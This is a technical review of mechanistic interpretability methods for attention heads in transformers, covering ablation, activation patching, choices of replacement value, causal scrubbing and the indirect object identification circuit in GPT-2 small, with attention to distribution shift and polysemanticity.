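# Distribution shift and polysemanticity as limits on attention-head interventions

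## Attention heads, ablation and patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of the network produce these scores and what each part contributes. Much of that research concerns attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still the field's usual test case, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

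The standard way to find out what a head does is to intervene on it. Researchers used to infer a head's function from its attention patterns, which show the earlier words it draws on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how that practice lost credibility. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns can yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. That year, Michel and colleagues also switched off the heads of BERT, an early Google transformer, one at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. They found that most heads contributed very little.

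Experiments of this type are now the main evidence for claims about what a head does. Kadem and Zheng list two open problems with them. Distribution shift means that the intervention can put the model in an internal state it never reaches in normal use. Polysemanticity means that one head can perform several unrelated functions, and an experiment on one task may reveal only one of them. How serious each problem is depends on exactly what the intervention changes.

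### What a head computes

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2, every layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information between positions. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to produce the logits.

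Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the attention layer reads it. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. With three of them it computes a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ scores how relevant $j$ is to $i$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one over all positions up to and including $i$:

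$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small, and the table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. The head takes the average of the values under those weights and projects it back up to the width of the residual stream, 768 in GPT-2 small:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

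An attention head's weight matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ (the QK circuit) determines where the head attends, and the product $W_O W_V$ (the OV circuit) determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. An attention pattern shows only where a head attends, so two heads with the same pattern can write entirely different things.

Most software does not compute heads one by one. It stacks the vectors $r_i$ of all $H$ heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. But if one cuts that matrix into blocks, one per head, the product falls apart into a sum:

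$$\left[W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\; W_O^{H}\right]\begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1}\\ r_i^{2}\\ \vdots\\ r_i^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

An attention layer adds the sum of its heads' separate contributions to the residual stream, so it is meaningful to delete or exchange one of them. This holds only if the code intervenes before the projection mixes the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found working code that intervened afterward. The contributions are independent only within the layer. Every later head and MLP reads their sum, so changing one contribution alters the input to everything after it.

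An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and now reaches "Ada" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head has already written into the residual stream at "Lovelace" that the preceding token was "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the new "Ada" matches that information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it, raising its logit as the next token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition does not rule out other behaviour, and they also found that the same heads seem to complete looser, more abstract patterns.

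### Removing an output or exchanging it

An ablation requires two runs of the model on the same prompt, the first without changes. In the second, the experimenter replaces what the head would add to the residual stream with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the head's average output over a set of texts, its output on an unrelated text, or an optimised constant.

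*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all induction heads in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to infer the structure of synthetic sequences from context. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect on performance. Without that comparison, the drop could have been explained by the loss of any heads at all.

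Activation patching replaces the head's output on one prompt with its output on another. The account in *PatchLens* (2026) boils it down to two prompts and three runs, and it carries over to a single head directly:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the head's output.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
3. Run the target prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

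*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations, mainly because it offers more control. An activation in the Colosseum prompt may encode that the text is in English, that it states where something is, and which landmark it concerns. Ablation removes all of this at once. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes the language. However, the result is always relative to the pair of prompts, so a head that contributes "the answer is a city" will appear to have no effect if both prompts call for a city.

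The direction of the patch matters too. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Denoising patches a head's clean output into the corrupted run to test whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches the corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the clean output is necessary to keep the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit, in which a component C depends on A and B, to show that the two tests can give different results. If C needs both, restoring A in a corrupted run achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does nothing because B still works. So noising will miss a head if another can replace it, and denoising will miss a head that works only together with others.

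### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. It changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Huang measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 99.5% on a task of copying repeated words and at 0.0% on small additions. Ablation cannot lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, removing a head can greatly reduce the model's confidence without flipping any answers.

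Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, can rise or fall on both copying and addition, where Huang's averages were −0.83 and −7.44 respectively. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it hardly rises once the model is nearly certain, and that it does not distinguish a head that favours the right name from one that favours names in general.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, which lets researchers add up the contributions of single heads. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most, but they warn that it can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell. A corrupted run usually puts high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit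 and can look like a recovery.

Whatever the readout, there are two different quantities to measure. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take the definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y(u)$ be the readout on prompt $u$, $Z$ the head's output, $z'$ the replacement value, $M$ all other components and $m(u)$ the values they normally take on $u$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter forces a value. Then

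$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

Ordinary ablation and patching measure a head's total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later components. The direct effect includes only the change in the head's own output to the final residual stream, with everything else held fixed. If the final normalisation is also held fixed, one can calculate the direct effect without running the model again, by multiplying the change in the head's output by the unembedding matrix.

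*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head's output adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The ablation's direct effect is about −0.5 and its total effect is −0.2, so later components compensate for 0.3. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects and almost no direct effects, because they influence the output through other components.

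### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combined most of these ideas in a study of indirect object identification. This task uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 and an average probability of 49% for the right name. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", so most of the remaining probability must go to other words.

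They looked for the circuit for this behaviour, the subset of the model's components responsible for it, and identified 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers write a head as layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Attends | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | from the last word to "Mary" | copies the name, raising its logit |
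| Negative Name Mover (10.7, 11.10) | from the last word to the names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| S-Inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | from the last word to the second "John" | keeps the Name Movers off "John" |
| Duplicate Token | from the second "John" to the first | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | from the second "John" to the word after the first | sends the same signal by another route |
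| Previous Token | from the word after the first "John" back to it | supplies what the induction heads match on |
| Backup Name Mover | varied | takes over when the Name Movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using a refinement of patching they call path patching. Ordinary patching lets every later component react to the new output, whereas path patching passes it only along chosen paths, such as straight to the logits or into the queries of one particular head. Their corrupted prompts kept the template but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, the logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and rose sharply for 10.7 and 11.10.

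That located the heads but didn't show what they do, so labels such as "Name Mover" are based on further tests. On average, the Name Movers placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues then applied each head's OV circuit to name tokens, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

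Next they looked for what steers the Name Movers' attention. Patching paths into the Name Movers' queries identified four heads. With all four patched, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the four were named S-Inhibition heads. Patching paths into the values of those heads identified four earlier heads, two of which attended to the first "John" and two to the word after it. The second pair behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens. Induction heads are known for predicting the next token, but in this circuit their output is useful because it marks the position of an earlier one. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position reduced it less than 8% as much.

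To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences, and the logit difference stayed at 87% of the full model's. But when they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

The circuit was still a common reference four years later, when Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, used it to test an assumption behind every circuit diagram. The assumption is that if patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, it will still do so after an upstream head has changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot test this, so they changed an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover together. With the Name Mover's output held fixed, its effect shifted by a median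 of only 2.62% of its usual size. For this connection, at least, the effect measured by patching a single head remains nearly the same when the upstream head changes.

The table describes the roles of heads in particular trained networks, and doesn't show how transformers in general solve such tasks. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single head was enough to carry the answer to a task with 99% accuracy, while in another, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads and reached 97%.

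### Three claims that one experiment can seem to support

Calling 9.9 a Name Mover packs together three statements of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that changing the head's output changes the readout on these prompts, with this replacement value. Path patching directly supports this for head 9.9. A stronger claim is that the head does X, in this case that it copies the name it attends to. An intervention on the whole head cannot establish this alone, since a drop in the logit difference looks the same whatever the head was doing. Establishing it also took the attention patterns and the copying test. The strongest claim is that X is the head's function, meaning that X describes its behaviour across ordinary text. Fifteen templates of one sentence type provide little evidence for that.

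The negative heads show how naming a head after its behaviour on one task can mislead. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later redescribed 10.7 and 11.10 as copy-suppressing heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises that work as showing that 10.7 pushes down whatever token the model is currently predicting. The name "Negative Name Mover" was accurate for sentences about Mary and John, where that token is a name, but it is far too narrow to describe the head in general.

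Huang similarly distinguishes correlation, intervention effect and mechanistic role, in increasing order of strength, and gives a case where the evidence supports an intervention effect but not a mechanistic role. Huang selected the five heads whose ablation hurt the copying task most. On fresh examples, ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The selected heads clearly mattered, but it was doubtful whether they mattered for copying in particular. Ablating them harmed copying more than addition, but random heads matched that margin fairly often (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore declines to say that these heads "compute induction".

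Off-distribution activations, internal states that the model does not produce on its normal inputs, cast doubt on claims about whether a head matters and what it does. Huang's experiments set head outputs to zero, and Huang concedes that part of the measured effect may be the model's response to a vector it never encountered in training. In that case, the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the head matters on ordinary inputs, and the operation that researchers infer from it may occur only because of the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda judge that patching in an output from a real prompt tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. Patching still combines a head's output from one text with the rest of the model's activations from another.

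Polysemanticity does not undermine the claim that a head matters for a task, but it does undermine claims about which function the task relies on and what the head does in general. Suppose a head copies names in some contexts and tracks open brackets in others. Ablating it removes both functions, so a drop in performance on a task does not show which one the task relied on. And if the test sentences contain no brackets, every experiment on them will suggest that the head only copies names.

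## Zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacement values

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Let $h(x)$ be the head's output on prompt $x$, and let $F(x;a)$ be the model's prediction on $x$ when the head writes $a$ instead. The unmodified prediction is $F(x) = F(x;h(x))$. $D$ stands for the prompts from which the researcher draws, usually examples of one task. These are the main replacement values:

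| Replacement | Value of $a$ | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing | What happens if the head adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$ | the average output over $D$ | Does the variation in the head's output matter? |
| Resampled | $h(x')$, with $x'$ drawn from $D$ independently of $x$ | the usual range of outputs, unconnected to $x$ | Does it matter that the output belongs to this prompt? |
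| Corrupted prompt | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ changes the key words of $x$ | whatever does not depend on the changed words | Does the head carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Optimal constant | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x;a), F(x))$ | the constant that disturbs predictions least | How well could the model do without the head's information about $x$? |

### Zero and the mean

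*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and the variation around that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The difference can be large because later layers learned during training to work with the constant part. For example, a head that writes the same vector on every prompt carries no information about the prompt, and mean ablation changes nothing. But zeroing the head shifts the input to every later layer, so it may look important.

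*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. One exception is a model trained with dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that such a model learns to treat zero as the sign of a missing component. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model. It also encourages many components to share the same work, which makes the model harder to decompose.

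The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. In indirect object identification, every prompt stops just before a name. A mean over these prompts can keep the part of a head's output that indicates a name comes next, which a mean over general web text would mostly lose. Researchers usually take a separate mean at each token position. This causes a minor problem when only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, because the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson, who averaged over 20,000 prompts, pooled the late positions to avoid this.

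The mean can also be a vector that the head never writes. Take a head that writes $(4,0)$ on half its inputs and $(0,4)$ on the rest. Its mean output is $(2,2)$, which has a length of about 2.8 instead of 4. Suppose the next layer contains two neurons that compute

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, a_1 - 3), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, a_2 - 3)$$

On every normal input, one neuron outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. At the average input, $(2,2)$, both output 0, which never happens on a normal input, even though each neuron's average output over normal inputs is 0.5. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the rest of the model is linear in the head's output and the loss is squared error. In real transformers, the rest of the model is not linear because it includes normalisation, softmaxes and MLPs.

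Mean ablation can therefore be out-of-distribution. Whether this does any damage depends on how later layers use the two silent neurons. If they only compare $n_1$ with $n_2$, they get a tie, which is a sensible response to missing information. If another unit activates whenever both neurons are silent, the ablation adds an effect unrelated to the head's normal role.

### Resampling and causal scrubbing

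Resampling replaces the head's output with one the head writes on some input. In the example, it inserts $(4,0)$ or $(0,4)$ at random, so half the prompts get the right value back and half get the wrong one.

The main argument for resampling comes from Redwood Research's 2022 proposal, *Causal Scrubbing*. It argues that when people say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. This is weaker than saying that the model makes no use of the output, because the model may still need the output to have its usual size and spread. Inserting enormous numbers, for example, would nearly always break the model. A random draw preserves the size and spread and cuts only the connection to the current prompt. Zeros and means also remove the variation itself, which makes the ablated model slightly different from the one under study.

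Causal scrubbing extends this idea from single components to whole explanations. The researcher writes down the model's computation as a graph, the proposed explanation as a second graph, and which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the explanation. In Redwood Research's illustration, a network receives several numbers. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second number, D combines them with "or", and C is irrelevant. This permits two kinds of swap:

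1. On an input that begins with 5, A's activation can come from an input that begins with 8, because both numbers are above 3.
2. C's activation can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works back from the output to the input and, in a single run, makes such swaps at random wherever the hypothesis allows them. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should stay about the same. A large drop means that the hypothesis omits something the model uses. Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They tested, for example, the claim that two heads check that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while another head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.

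For an attention head, this is a more demanding test than removal. The hypothesis that a head copies names implies that many specific swaps should be harmless, and any of these predictions could fail. Passing does not prove the hypothesis, because the method checks whether a component groups inputs as the hypothesis predicts, and Redwood Research acknowledge that some incorrect hypotheses will pass.

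The drawback of resampling is that the inserted output carries information about a different prompt. Li and Janson compared its effect on indirect object identification and on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete the second year in a sentence about a conflict that lasted from 1812 to "18". All Greater-Than prompts share one template, so two random prompts differ only in the subject and the years, and the loss from resampling is low. The loss is high for indirect object identification, where prompts come from many templates and may differ at almost every position. Part of that loss comes from mixing sentences with different structures.

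### Corrupted prompts and Gaussian noise

Taking the replacement from a corrupted version of the same prompt avoids most of this mixing. For Greater-Than, the usual corruption changes the starting year to one ending in "01", which makes almost any completion valid. Ablation of this kind is the same operation as activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" among the other names for patching.

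The method needs pairs of prompts that match token by token. Li and Janson give an example of a pair that doesn't, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so patching would insert information about the wrong word at nearly every position. A corrupted prompt also removes only part of the information, because its activations still depend on the original prompt and may contain clues that help with the task.

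Experimenters can corrupt a prompt without needing a matching one by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones. They used Gaussian noise scaled to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. With both methods, they restored one clean output at a time, so the head under study had its normal output while the rest of the model ran on the corrupted input.

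One experiment compared token replacement with noise as ways to corrupt the second "John" in 500 prompts about Mary and John. Token replacement changed it to "Mary", which gives a normal sentence with the opposite answer. A head counted as detected if restoring it had an effect more than two standard deviations from the average. When the effect was measured by the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. Noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads, but it also detected a Duplicate Token head that token replacement missed.

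Noise also made head 0.10, a Duplicate Token head that normally helps the model, appear to worsen performance when it was restored. This head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embeddings directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

The Name Movers provide the clearest evidence that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, they place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, they behave the same way with the two names exchanged. Under noise, they place 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-Inhibition heads, which normally steer the Name Movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but about half of it under noise (0.49). An S-Inhibition head can look less important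 under noise merely because the heads that use its output no longer work properly.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of MLP layers produced peaks two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peaks. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist. Their results also depended on which word they corrupted. When they changed the first two names instead of the repeated one, nearly every technique detected all three Name Movers.

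### The optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. They distinguish two reasons why an ablated model does worse. The first is deletion, the loss of information about the prompt that later layers needed, and only this loss reflects what the component contributes. The second is spoofing, in which the replacement value either makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or conflicts with the other activations and produces a state that no training input produced.

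Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, whose output depends entirely on one component. If that component's information is missing, a sensible output is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead has the value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

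To keep spoofing as small as possible, they choose the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest average loss. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. Zero, mean and resampled values all have something in common with $a^*$: none of them depends on the current prompt. For any replacement of this kind, the average loss is an average over constants, and it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant:

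$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x;a), F(x)) \;\ge\; \min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x;a), F(x))$$

All these methods delete all the information about $x$ in the head's output. If one of them causes more loss than $a^*$, the excess cannot be due to deletion, so Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. $a^*$ has no formula, so they find it by gradient descent starting from the mean. For attention heads, they optimise the 64 numbers that the head computes before its output projection, which keeps the constant within the subspace the head can write to.

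They measured all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification:

| Replacement | Average loss | Share of loss above the optimal constant (median component) | Rank correlation with corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 88.9% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 82.3% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 67.0% | 0.825 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 11.1% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0% | 0.907 |

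For a typical component, then, a better constant would have avoided most of the loss measured with zeros, means or resampled values. These shares are lower bounds on spoofing, because the optimal constant may itself cause a little. The argument doesn't strictly apply to corrupted prompts, which leave some information about $x$ in place. Their loss is close to the optimal constant's for the median component but more than eight times as high on average, so the gap must be much wider for some components. The methods agree more on the ranking of components than on the size of their effects, though zero ablation ranks them quite differently from the others.

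The choice of replacement value also affects how good a known circuit looks. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit with means, resampled values or corrupted prompts, a search algorithm found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had built by hand and had 84 to 85% less loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods had penalised a broadly correct circuit for spoofing by the components outside it.

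They also replaced noise with an optimal constant in a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With the constant, restoring a window of five attention layers, 30 to 34, at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. The peak recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated the layers that mattered from the rest more clearly.

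Even with a low loss, $a^*$ may be a vector that the head never outputs. Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention on an internal component is strictly off-distribution, since a model's activations almost determine one another and changing one creates a combination that never occurs. They judge an intervention by whether it misleads later computation. That is a better criterion than novelty alone, but a low loss is imperfect evidence that a replacement meets it, because an optimised constant could get the right answer by activating a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson concede this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because idle mechanisms would waste capacity. The Backup Name Movers are a reason to doubt that argument, since they take over in this task when the main heads are knocked out.

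Some components also have no neutral value. If a head always conveys strong and exact information, any constant that replaces its output will indicate a particular kind of input.

### When the choice changes the result

In May 2026, an independent researcher posted a case in which a finding appeared with one replacement value and vanished with another. The model was Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here about 16,000. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which head drove it, the researcher ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a token recurred:

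| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature when its output is replaced with zeros, but replacing any head's output with its mean doesn't reduce the feature. The researcher concluded that the apparent circuit came from forcing the head into a state it never reaches. That may be right, but it is also possible that the mean preserved the signal that activates the feature. The mean came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so it would keep the feature active if head 3 writes much the same "this is a repeat" signal on all of them. A mean over text without repetitions would help to tell the two explanations apart. For a different feature, ablating head 6 caused a drop of about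 30% with both methods. The experiment was small, with one model, one layer and no resampling, and the percentages come from a single run.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar sensitivity in faithfulness scores for whole circuits. A faithfulness score is the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They list six choices in designing such a test, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

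Wang and colleagues originally scored the circuit for indirect object identification at 87%, replacing the outputs of heads outside it with their means. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced the means with resampled outputs, and lower scores again when they ablated every token position. When they ablated connections instead of heads, at the positions that the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This last test most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

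Performance fell most sharply for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Resampling the values outside the circuit reduced its accuracy to 0%, although guessing would give 33%. The score therefore depends heavily on what the other components output. This does not refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact.

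In other experiments, the choice between zeros and means made little difference. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, selected for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop on GSM8K was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. On plain arithmetic, it was 60.2 with zeros and 55.4 with means, and on general tasks it was 1.0 with both.

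These results are more reassuring about large effects than about single heads. Li and Subramani removed many components at once and measured accuracy, and in the two Gemma models one of their methods selected circuits made almost entirely of MLPs. Individual effects can also differ in size even when the correlation is high. The five mathematics heads had a strong effect that survives either treatment, whereas the Gemma experiment concerned one head and one internal feature. The replacement value probably matters most for small effects and fine-grained readouts, though no study here tested this directly.

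Mean ablation can also be too weak to be useful. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that it often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The study therefore used zero ablation instead. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues respond to these disagreements by arguing that the ablation, along with the set of prompts, helps specify the task. Their best evidence is a model built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know in advance how the model works. The model computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The connection from its input to its only active attention head carries nothing useful except the position of each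 token, which is the same for every input. The circuit therefore needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it.

An earlier study tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on models of this kind, and all three appeared to fail. The methods used resampling, but the study judged them against the circuits required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling and had all three methods ablate connections, every method recovered those circuits perfectly. They apply the same reasoning to Mary and John, where they say a researcher should use zeros to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, or means over similar sentences to take that decision for granted and find how the model picks the right name.

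This explains many conflicts between zero-ablation and mean-ablation results. Zero ablation removes the constant part of a head's output and mean ablation keeps it, so the two methods test different claims and both results can be correct. Li and Janson do not count a constant as information about the prompt. If zeroing a head removes a constant that later layers need, they classify the damage as spoofing, whereas Miller and colleagues would count it as the loss of something the task requires. Some of Li and Janson's 88.9% for zero ablation may therefore be a real contribution that the head makes on every prompt.

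The argument explains conflicts between means and resampled values from the same prompts much less well. Both keep what is constant across the prompts and break the link between the head's output and the current prompt, so by this standard they should define the same task. Yet they gave different scores for indirect object identification. In the sports experiment, using means throughout the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, as one would expect if the information about the athlete were gone. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and steered the model towards that sport. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, rather than deletion, however the task is defined.

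The argument also cannot explain the effect of sample size. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification scored higher when they computed the means from more prompts, even though a larger sample gives a better estimate of the same mean and leaves the task unchanged.

When the ablation defines the task, a circuit's score measures only how the circuit performs when the other components' outputs are replaced with zeros, means or outputs from other prompts. To conclude from this how the model works on ordinary text, a researcher must also show that the remaining components respond to those values roughly as they do to normal ones.

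## How activations the model never produces distort results

Whether later components respond normally to a replacement value depends partly on how far the new state is from the states the model reaches by itself. Let $D$ again be the prompts under study and $h(x)$ the head's output on prompt $x$. Let $R(x)$ be everything else that reaches later components, namely the residual stream entering the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. An ordinary run produces the pair $(h(x), R(x))$. Replacing the head's output with $a$ produces $(a, R(x))$, which is off-distribution if no prompt in $D$ produces it.

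The head's output may itself be unnatural, as when the mean of $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ came out as $(2,2)$. Or the head may write something that it does write on other prompts, while the rest of the model is in a state that never accompanies that output:

$$\text{unnatural output:}\quad a \neq h(x') \ \text{ for all } x' \in D$$

$$\text{unnatural combination:}\quad a = h(x') \ \text{ for some } x' \in D, \ \text{ but } (a, R(x)) \neq (h(x''), R(x'')) \ \text{ for all } x'' \in D$$

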